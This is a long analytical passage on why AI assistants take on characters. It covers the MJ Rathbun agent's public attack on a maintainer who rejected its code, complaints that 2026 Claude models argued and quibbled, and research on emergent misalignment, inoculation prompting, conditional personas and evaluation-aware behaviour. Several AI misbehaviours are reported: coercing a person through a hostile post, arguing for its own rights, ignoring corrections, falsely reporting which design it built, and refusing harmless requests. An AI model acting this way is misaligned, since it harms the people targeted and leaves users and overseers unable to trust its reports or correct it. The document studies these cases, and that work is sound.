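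The agent's task also mattered, whether or not pursuing a task gives an agent a goal of its own. It was supposed to get fixes into scientific software, and Shambaugh was blocking it. Anthropic, which calls the incident "a real-world warning sign", describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The log partly supports this. The next steps listed there include watching whether he "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. But they also include building "a case for AI contributor rights", which would not get any code accepted. An agent concerned only with contributing fixes could have asked for an explanation or moved on to another project, and either would have taken less effort than a public fight.

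Discussions of the case tend to overlook that the operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub. A post about the closed request was therefore part of its job, and only the hostility needs a special explanation. If nobody directed the attack, the most plausible reading is that the agent wrote publicly because of its task, was combative because of the file, and took its accusations from the genre. One incident can't show how much each factor contributed, or whether any of them would have been enough alone.

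### What a rerun would have to vary

An experimenter could copy the project to a private network, have agents submit the same change, and reject it. Agents would get the published personality file, OpenClaw's standard one, or none, and only some would get the instruction to blog. Some rejections would cite the rule about human contributors, and others the fragility of the speedup. To test the effect of the task, the experimenter could tell some agents that their job ends when they submit a fix, so that a rejection would not mean they had failed. The experiment would have to be repeated with several models, since the operator has not said which one the agent used.

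If the file was the main cause, hostility should depend on which file the agent has, even when the maintainer rejects the code for technical reasons. If the genre was the main cause, hostility should fall sharply when the maintainer criticises the code instead of the contributor, but an agent with the standard file should still respond to personal criticism with hostility. An agent driven by the task should stop pursuing the matter once acceptance no longer matters, and while acceptance does matter, it should try whatever works, including politeness.

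The experiment would need many runs because such attacks may be rare. Shambaugh knew of no other attack by this agent, although it went on submitting code to other projects. Suppose the published file leads to an attack in 5% of runs and the standard file in 1%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 280 runs with each file, for a single model and rejection message. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this kind.

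### Harm done in character

One commenter told Shambaugh that he was arguing with software and that there was "NO ONE THERE". Another thought that people were reading too much into a program that imitates what it has seen online. Both may be right about the agent, but the role play could still have done harm.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* makes the point that an agent that pretends to write a program, and produces one that runs, has written a program. Likewise, an agent that publishes an accusation while playing a character has still published it. When Copilot, playing SupremacyAGI, threatened users with torture, it had no means of carrying out the threat. The Rathbun character had a website, a GitHub account and a real person's name, and a post accusing someone of prejudice does damage as soon as people read it.

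Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post without his account or the full discussion. He spent hours that day writing a reply. The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story about the incident that included quotations from him made up by an AI tool, and had to withdraw it. Shambaugh considered himself unusually well prepared, since he already knew how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the web, and he expected the next targets to be less prepared.

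If the operator had ordered the attack, the harm to Shambaugh would have been the same, but the blame would be different, and so would the case's value as evidence about personas. Shambaugh wrote on the pull request that responsibility rests with whoever deployed the agent. The agent later disputed this, arguing that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But the operator could have shut it down, and he left it running for six days after the attack.

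A reader who builds agent software pointed out that the personality file was also the only safeguard. The rule against being an asshole was part of the character, so it worked only as well as the model played that character. The operator had told the agent, "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent had needed his approval before publishing each post, he could have stopped the attack, whatever character the model was playing.

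## Complaints that Claude became argumentative in 2026

When MJ Rathbun wrote its attack, its personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not stand down. From April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude argued over side issues in ordinary conversation and wouldn't let a point go, though this behaviour was milder than MJ Rathbun's. The complaints concern Opus 4.7 (released that April), Opus 4.8 (late May) and Fable 5 (June 9).

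### What users reported

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, made the fullest complaint in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* (June 2026). He says the problem began with Opus 4.7, eased a little in 4.8 and became insufferable in Fable. He describes Claude as treating every exchange as a debate, adding caveats about things he never said and quibbling over wording without ever granting that his main point stands. Some arguments are about recent news, like Gemini 3's dispute over the date, and a web search proves him right. By his account, Claude then raises less and less relevant objections to have the last word.

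Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026) collects dozens of users' reactions to Claude Opus 4.7. One user called it "uniquely pedantic, argumentative, and overly literal". Another pasted in a revised text, and Claude wrongly insisted that it was identical to the previous version. Claude refused to move on, so the user had to start a new chat.

Other users liked being contradicted. One had shown the same long unpublished story to each new model, and Opus 4.7 was the first to point out the story's faults unprompted and suggest useful improvements. Another compared Opus 4.6 to someone with a concussion, peppy and sycophantic. This user found 4.7 more level-headed but wondered whether it argued back by reflex. The journalist Kelsey Piper noticed traces of the condescension that others described, but was impressed because 4.7 seemed to have standards for what it could claim to know. Mowshowitz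 worried that 4.7 agreed with him too much.

Cohen also ran a small test. He asked Fable a question, got a reply he found obnoxious, and put the same question to Opus 4.6, which gave a bland but reasonable answer. He then told Opus 4.6 what Fable had replied, without hinting at his own opinion, and it said roughly that the reply was obnoxious. This is slightly better evidence than Cohen's impression alone. But Opus 4.6 could see its own answer while judging Fable's, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models favour their own answers when they can see them. A fairer test would show a fresh model many pairs of replies in random order, without naming the models that wrote them.

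These are anecdotes from people who chose to post about a chatbot, so they can't show how common the arguing was. Cohen's verdict on Fable is also based on three days' use at most, because he wrote while Anthropic had the model suspended. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that compares models on longer tasks, provides some rough evidence against the complaints. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Fable led it by a record margin on praise relative to complaints, although it was harder to steer than its rivals. But people may well have praised its work and still disliked talking to it.

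### What Anthropic's tests found

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Much of the evidence on character comes from an automated audit. One model plays the user and sets up scenes, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for traits such as sycophancy and warmth. The audit of Opus 4.8 consisted of 2,600 sessions based on about 1,300 scenarios. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic includes, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

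The cards also summarise informal feedback from people who used each model before its release, and the two kinds of evidence don't always agree.

| Model | Informal feedback before release | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Gave in when users pushed back | Sycophancy close to earlier Claude models |
| Opus 4.8, May | Argued too much about facts, and was mildly sycophantic | Fewer needless refusals than 4.7 |
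| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Stopped work early, made things up, wrote densely | Less discouraging and moralising than Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5, July | Condescending, especially in early versions | Slightly more condescending |

Feedback from Anthropic's expert testers on Opus 4.7 was nearly the opposite of the public complaints. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that they found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". The model's audit score for sycophancy was similar to those of earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

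Opus 4.8 is the closest match. Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (2026) lists "excessive argumentativeness on factual claims" and a bad tone in refusals among the themes of early feedback. Early users also complained of overconfidence, but a dedicated test found a tenth as much of it as in Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the feedback doesn't fit its measurements.

Anthropic's published evidence counts against Cohen's claim, which implies that Fable 5 should look worst. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that has the same weights (the same trained network) as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for the pair (2026) introduces a "wet blanket" score for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Mythos 5 did better on it than Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic never released to the general public. Mythos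 5 also refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model, and arguing is not a main theme in early feedback on it. However, the comparison with Mythos Preview is little help to a user who had moved to Fable 5 from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic describes all three models as similar in character.

For Opus 5, unlike earlier models, the measurements matched users' complaints about tone. Anthropic's *System Card* for it (2026) reports that the audit detected slightly more condescension, "echoing informal reports". Early users also said that the model made confident claims and later withdrew them with theatrical apologies. When a user pressed it to accept a claim it could identify as false, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but less often than every other recent model that Anthropic tested.

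The audits could easily miss what annoyed Cohen. Their definition of sycophancy covers excessive praise and the validation of bad ideas, and their measure of needless refusal covers requests that Claude turns down, so neither includes correct but pointless quibbles. Anthropic also tests the models mostly outside its own apps, so it may not catch behaviour caused by an app's system prompt. Some users suspected the prompt, and one reported that Fable became friendly in Anthropic's coding tool once the standard system prompt was removed.

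### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic had a good reason to train Claude to disagree more. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used automated tools to pick out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model then judged whether the replies were sycophantic, by whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly.

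| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| User did not push back | 9% |
| User pushed back | 18% |

Relationship advice produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on it. Users also objected to Claude's advice in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

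The researchers identified ways users pressed Claude into agreement, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then created artificial conversations that followed these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic used this material to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

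The researchers tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models.

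### Suspicion learned from safety training

Cohen offers four explanations for the arguing. One is that Anthropic trained Claude so heavily to resist misuse that it now expects everyone to try to trick it. He describes this as a habit from post-training that has spread to situations where it doesn't belong. It would be a persona explanation if the training made the Assistant a suspicious character, much as training on insecure code made some models broadly malicious.

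In either version, needless refusals should increase along with the arguing, and the arguing should be worst near dangerous subjects. But refusals fell from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and again with Mythos 5, while Cohen found Fable the most argumentative of the three. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was sometimes polite to users whom its internal activity marked as abusive, which suggests some wariness of users that did not show in its replies.

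Cohen's main example is weak. When he asked Fable about policies for disclosing security flaws, the system switched him to an Opus model. Such switches are triggered by a classifier that screens conversations for risky subjects, and Mowshowitz points out that it is entirely separate from Fable. The classifier is crude, and the switch is little evidence of how argumentative Fable is.

The explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. One tester found that the model refused more than half of a set of harmless word puzzles. For a few days after launch, some of its suspicion came from a bug that inserted an irrelevant reminder about malware into many conversations. At least one user complained of constant malware checks before Anthropic fixed the bug.

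### A clumsy correction of sycophancy

Cohen also suspects a botched attempt to make Claude less sycophantic. He argues that if a developer simply trains a model to disagree more, it will probably become rude. He particularly dislikes the phrase "I'd like to gently push back", which he finds passive-aggressive. Such a stock phrase suggests a habit, but the persona selection model explains why Claude's whole character might change.

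Suppose that a model starts with three candidate personas for the Assistant: a flatterer with a probability of 60%, a fair-minded adviser with 35% and a contrarian with 5%. When a user is wrong, the flatterer disagrees 10% of the time, the adviser 90% and the contrarian always. Ten training examples in which the Assistant rightly disagrees reduce the flatterer's probability to almost zero. They also raise the contrarian's to 29%, because the contrarian is slightly more likely than the adviser to disagree in each one. A single further example in which the Assistant accepts a correct objection lowers the contrarian's probability to about 4%, if the adviser would accept the objection 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%.

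These numbers are invented, but they show what to look for in the training data. The patterns Anthropic describes had led Claude to give in when it should have held firm, and its account mentions no conversations in which the user's objection was right. The grading might still have kept contrarians out, since the constitution calls for much more than disagreement.

The timing fits, because complaints began with the first widely available model that had this training. But if overcorrection made Fable the worst of the three, Fable should also be the least sycophantic. The outside tests that Mowshowitz cites conflict on this. In one, Fable had slipped back to the level of Opus 4.5 or 4.6, while in another it ranked first. Results for Opus 4.7 were also mixed, as one tester called it the least sycophantic model ever and another ranked it in the middle, near Opus 4.6.

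Some users' own instructions may have caused the overcorrection. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, found that his old instruction against sycophancy now made Claude object so readily that it missed his point. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it warned that the model took literally some instructions that earlier models had interpreted loosely or partly skipped. An instruction to challenge the user might therefore have suited earlier models but been too strong for Opus 4.7. Users with such an instruction can test this explanation by deleting the instruction and seeing whether Claude argues less.

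### Quarrelsome forum text

The explanation on Cohen's list that relies most purely on persona is that Claude has learned from too many Reddit threads, or perhaps from arguments among Anthropic's employees, in which everyone wants the last word. This accounts well for the combination of traits he describes, because quibbling, answering a claim nobody made and refusing to let the other side finish are all familiar from online arguments, and little connects them except that the same sort of person does all three.

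Forum text explains the change between models less well. Opus 4.6 must have learned from plenty of it too, and Cohen finds that model bland. Either Anthropic added much more forum text for Opus 4.7, for which there is no evidence, or the model could already produce the quarrelsome character and something in post-training made it more likely to. In the second case, forum text and the correction of sycophancy are parts of one explanation, because the model learned the character from forum text and the correction made it appear more often. Researchers could test this by having the base models behind Opus 4.6 and 4.7 continue the same unfinished arguments. If added forum text caused the change, the newer base model should already be more quarrelsome.

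Anthropic may also have partly intended this character. It gave Mythos Preview employees' internal discussions of the model and had it generate a description of its own behaviour. *Section 7*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the description was of an opinionated, non-deferential thinking partner that challenges how questions are framed. Someone who wanted a simple answer could experience that as arguing. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, and Anthropic offered these observations only as illustrations.

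### Training weighted towards code

Cohen is most confident in his last explanation, that Anthropic has let Claude's conversation decline because coding brings in the money and has well-known benchmarks, while conversation has no comparable score. He says Fable often misunderstands him and then argues against something he didn't mean, and that it even loses track of who a pronoun refers to.

This explanation relies mainly on lost skill and needs no persona. If it is right, arguments should follow misreadings and stop once the user restates the point plainly. The dispute over the pasted text began with a mistake about what the user had written, but lost skill doesn't explain why Claude refused to move on.

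Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.7 did read conversations less carefully. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 59.2% on a test of finding the right item in very long conversations, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. He attributes the difference to the large amount of reasoning that Opus 4.6 did on that test. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons, and Ethan Mollick found that it often treated anything other than mathematics or code as low effort and gave worse answers as a result. Less reasoning outside those areas would explain why a model codes well but argues against things nobody said. It can't explain Fable's behaviour, because Fable always reasons before it replies.

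A persona explanation is also possible. A good code reviewer points out overlooked cases even when the program mostly works, and a model that has learned this role well may do the same in a conversation about someone's holiday. The researcher davidad observed that Opus 4.7 knew more about science and less about celebrities than its predecessor, programmed better, followed instructions less well, and was less interested in pointless puzzles. When shown this description, Opus 4.7 called this type a gifted nerd. If this persona is the cause, the caveats should be as frequent in small talk as in technical work, whereas lost skill should produce caveats that cluster around ambiguous sentences.

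### The same question in two threads

One reader who agreed with Cohen had put the same question to Opus 4.8 in two separate threads. The model used the same evidence both times but reached opposite conclusions. It argued with the reader in the thread where they had already been arguing about something else, and was friendly and supportive in the other, where there had been no quarrel.

A persona explanation predicts this, because a character who is already quarrelling would interpret the evidence in a way that goes against the user. Anthropic relies on a similar effect in its sycophancy test, and compares trying to change Claude's direction partway through a conversation to steering a moving ship.

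Two threads are far too few to establish this, however. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that reaches one conclusion 80% of the time and the opposite one 20% of the time will contradict itself in 32% of pairs of threads, even if mood has no influence. Anthropic also reports in the system card that Opus 4.8 behaved more consistently across varied versions of a scenario than Anthropic's less capable models did, which is another reason for caution.

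The story also doesn't show which thread went wrong. The reader suspected the quarrelsome one, and when asked, Claude said it had argued too much because it had started that way. But as the reader realised, Claude may only have been agreeing again, since the reader had just suggested that fault. The friendly thread could have been the faulty one, with Claude bending the evidence to suit someone it was getting along with.

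An experimenter could settle this by asking questions with known answers after a quarrel, a friendly chat or a neutral exchange, all on unrelated subjects. Comparing accuracy across fifty runs of each would show which opening distorts the answers. The user's manner would need to stay the same throughout. Mowshowitz thinks Opus 4.7 responds unusually badly to people who berate it, but complaints alone can't confirm that, because people also become rude after a bad reply.

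### Telling a contrarian from a model that is right

Sycophancy tests usually have a user press the model to accept something false and count how often it gives in. A model that never gives in, even to users who are right, gets a perfect score. To detect a contrarian model, the test also needs correct objections, as in this invented comparison.

| Model | Accepts correct objections | Accepts wrong objections |
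|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 90% | 60% |
| Contrarian | 50% | 10% |
| Good listener | 90% | 10% |

The usual test doesn't distinguish the contrarian from the good listener, because both accept 10% of wrong objections. If q is the share of a user's objections that are correct, the flatterer responds properly to 0.4 + 0.5q of them and the contrarian to 0.9 − 0.4q. The flatterer therefore serves the user better when q is above about 0.56, and the contrarian does when q is lower. This may partly explain why the same model pleased some users and infuriated others. Experts discussing their own field are usually right when they object, and the contrarian responds worse to correct objections than to wrong ones.

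Reducing sycophancy doesn't have to make a model contrarian, since a good listener is less sycophantic than a flatterer without being more stubborn. There is little evidence that real training replaces one fault with the other. Early users of Opus 4.8 complained that the same model was both argumentative and sycophantic, and Gemma showed a similar mixture in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. Both findings suggest that stubbornness and deference are separate faults that a model can have together, so a lower score for one is weak evidence about the other. The Opus 4.8 system card also lists five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, three of which Anthropic labels "Ignored correction". These selected examples show that Claude sometimes rejects corrections in technical work, but not how often it does so or whether training against sycophancy made it worse.

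A user can check whether a model is being contrarian without knowing who is right. The user asks the same question in two new conversations, arguing for one side in the first and the opposite side in the second. A flatterer agrees with the user both times, a contrarian disagrees both times, and a model with a view of its own gives the same answer in both, though it may still be wrong. The answer should change only when the user adds new evidence.

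A true objection is useful only if it affects what the user should believe or do, and the model should drop it once the user has dealt with it. Anthropic describes a person who asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply partly disagrees with the user and tells them something they could use.

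A model can also argue too little when it is right. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a programmer described discussing two designs with Opus 4.7 and choosing one. Claude agreed, but built the other and reported that it had built the one he chose. He later decided that Claude's design was better, but by then he had taken Claude off the project, as he would have done with an intern who lied to him.

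## Experiments that change the training text

Cohen's explanations for why Claude argues are mostly claims about its training, and nobody outside Anthropic can change that training to test them. We also can't tell which explanation is right for the earlier incidents, because a screenshot of Bing's scolding fits several equally well.

A training experiment gives two copies of a model the same training except for one difference in the text. If the copies behave differently, and keep doing so when the experimenters repeat the training, that difference in the text is the cause. The most useful test of a persona explanation is to try the copies on subjects that the changed text never mentions, because if the model has taken on a character, the character's other traits should show up there too.

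### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of chosen examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the result, reports that there were 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole the user didn't ask for, without mentioning it.

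Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly, what it thought about women and men, and what it would ask for if it had one wish. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow fault.

The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the usual figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

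*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes four of the original researchers, describes two comparison sets used in the original experiment. One had the same requests but secure code in the replies. The other had the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Neither set made the model broadly harmful in the original tests, so neither fine-tuning on code nor insecure code causes the harm by itself.

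Training text without code can also cause misalignment. The OpenAI study trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other fields, and the advice in every field caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

The effect is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then had 12 open models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued, "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models became more harmful than their secure-code versions in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. The two consistent models each had over 200 billion parameters,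 the adjustable numbers in a network. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a weaker version of the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model using the original eight questions, so the choice of test may matter as much as size.

### How one fault could change a whole character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model. Someone who inserts a security hole into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious than to be a competent, honest assistant, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The model has also learned from its pre-training text that people who sabotage strangers' code are more likely than average to lie or give dangerous advice, so the Assistant takes on those traits too, although no example shows them.

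For two candidate characters, the update is

odds of malicious after = odds before × P(reply | prompt, malicious) / P(reply | prompt, helpful)

Suppose that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all programs and a helpful programmer does so in 1%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of a malicious character by 50. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters are equally likely to supply it, perhaps 90% of the time, so the example multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. This is why, on the persona account, the educational set was harmless.

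Simple copying doesn't explain the difference as easily. The replies in the two insecure sets were the same, so a model that only learned to imitate them should have behaved the same after training on either set. Copying also doesn't explain why a model trained on faulty programs would praise Nazis.

A separate experiment, also led by Betley and described by Dubiński and colleagues, shows the same kind of inference with a much more specific character. The researchers trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all used an unusual format. When a later prompt used that format and asked the model its name, 31% of replies included "Hitler". With the format, the model also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions. Without it, the model behaved normally.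 Many people like Wagner, but the 90 facts together fit one person, and the model inferred the rest of the character from them.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, which seems at first to count against this account. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of broader misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment results from overtraining and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

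However, late appearance is compatible with gradual inference. Suppose the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 10,000 and double at every step. The probability is about 2.5% after eight steps and 87% after 16. But the timing does rule out treating training as perfect reasoning. If each example favoured the malicious character by 50 to 1, three examples would overcome those starting odds, and these models saw 128 in every step.

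Training examples that contain nothing harmful pose a more serious difficulty. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. It became misaligned on the general questions too, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model perceived malign intent in the examples. Perhaps people who announce such tastes online are often trying to provoke. But the persona account could have explained just as easily why the model became a harmless eccentric, had that happened, so this result supports the account only weakly. The result does suggest that training a model to be contrarian about small things can have wider effects.

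### Asking for the fault during training

Tan and colleagues generalised the approach of the educational set. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code before fine-tuning, then tested the model without it. They call this inoculation prompting, because asking for a fault during training makes the model less likely to show it afterwards. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, the method reduced GPT-4.1 mini's misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%. The same instruction also worked for the unpopular tastes and for examples of cheating on tasks.

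Marks and colleagues compare this to a child playing a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

Tan and colleagues also tried a more specific version of the instruction, which said that the model's code often contained a subtle error, and it worked too. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work. So the benefit depended on what the instruction said, not simply on adding a paragraph during training and removing it for the test.

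In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method and tested it on four other faults. In one test, they trained a small model only on programs that passed the single test shown in the question but failed on any other input. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the model later cheated less and produced more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much less well.

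One objection is that the model may have learned a conditional rule, such as "write insecure code when someone asks for it". The test questions contain no such request, so a model following this rule would behave well without having inferred anything about character. Tan and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of this objection. A rule tied to the request should have prevented both insecure code and malice when nobody asked for insecure code. Their inoculated models still wrote insecure code on ordinary requests, as did the models trained on the educational set, but most of the malice did not carry over.

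### Other explanations for inoculation

Tan and colleagues prefer an explanation that doesn't mention character. Training changes a model most when the model gives the training answer a low probability. If an instruction already makes insecure code likely, training on that code should change the model's general behaviour less.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics problems in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Character hardly seems to matter here, and no theory of the speaker's motives is needed to explain the result.

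The two explanations overlap, because an instruction that makes a reply likely from any character also makes it unsurprising. Both predict what Wichers and colleagues found, which is that instructions that drew out more of a fault before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the settings where they could measure this.

The effects of small changes in wording are harder to explain with the persona account. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", although a reader would learn almost the same thing about the speaker from either. Tan and colleagues similarly found that instructions mentioning malice worked better than those mentioning only evil.

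Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how knowledge of characters can affect what a model learns, whichever explanation is right. They first trained a small model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German replies. When these replies came with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model began speaking German as Bob too. When they came with "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. The model already replied in German as Alice, so fitting the new replies did not require any change to how it replied as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice instruction did not stop German from spreading to Bob.

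Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often hides a bad character without removing it. They asked the educational models the usual questions inside a prompt about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this prompt and almost never without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time with the prompt. On the simple persona account, the users' requests should have fully explained the insecure code, so there should have been no malicious character for the classroom prompt to bring back.

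Harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be truth-seeking, could also bring out the bad character in a GPT-4.1 model that the researchers had themselves inoculated. The bad character appeared especially often when they told the model that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", the phrase in the instruction that xAI blamed for Grok's posts. The same prompts produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. Whether an instruction to be blunt is harmless may therefore depend on what the model has learned.

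Mixing the bad examples with good ones produces a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt resembles the relevant training text.

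*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour in Qwen2.5 models. The best predictor was how closely a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity resembled the effect of the training prompts. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. This could help explain why innocent-looking prompts sometimes have large effects, though the evidence is only correlational.

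These results support a looser persona account than one in which the Assistant is a single character, whether helpful or malicious. A model seems to learn which character goes with which kind of conversation, and it can learn a narrow habit without the character that would normally explain it. This matters for incidents like Bing's or the Gemini outbursts because a developer could test a chatbot thoroughly in ordinary conversation and miss a character that appears only in a particular kind of argument.

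### Habits a model has only read about

The experiments so far used training text that showed the assistant behaving in a certain way, but a model can also pick up a habit from a description. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

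Copying is a poor explanation here, because the model had no German replies from Pangolin to copy. It had learned a fact about a character and used that fact when writing as the character. However, the result depends on the name, so it doesn't show that reading about Pangolin would make the model speak German when writing as anyone else.

Hua and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with a description of the model itself. They trained Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

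These experiments make it more plausible that newer models learn from accounts of earlier chatbots, as *the void* suggested. A model could pick up Sydney's scolding or Gemini's despair this way even if its post-training included no examples of it, but nobody has shown that any particular chatbot became stubborn this way.

### Adding good and bad AI characters to pre-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems in pre-training text affect the resulting assistant. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). One version used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved either badly or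 well in high-stakes situations.

The test gave each model a situation and two possible actions. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues drew one group of questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote the invented documents around those questions. They wrote none for a second group, which they drew from textbooks.

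| Text used in pre-training | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents that showed AI behaving well had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the questions without matching documents. Adding documents that showed AI behaving badly had a small effect, limited to the questions with matching documents. The web text may already have contained so many bad examples that adding more made little difference.

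All four models then received the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more text about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant. That was true before post-training, but afterwards it held only for some versions, which Tice and colleagues had made by adding the text late in training.

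The experiment shows that a small amount of text can change the choices a model attributes to an AI assistant. It is weaker evidence about the assistant's character overall, because every question offered just two actions and the invented documents dealt with similar choices. The good examples also did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. If reading about well-behaved AI had given the Assistant a firm character, it might have resisted a few thousand bad examples better.

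Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to put the desired character into the pre-training text. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a comment partway through the text, in which an assistant reacted to it in the first person, following a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. A special marker before each comment indicated the change of speaker.

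The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained with the comments throughout pre-training, another with them only near the end, and a third with them at both stages. Two comparison models were trained without the comments, and one of these was also trained without harmful documents. All five then went through the same post-training, which used replies written in the commenter's character.

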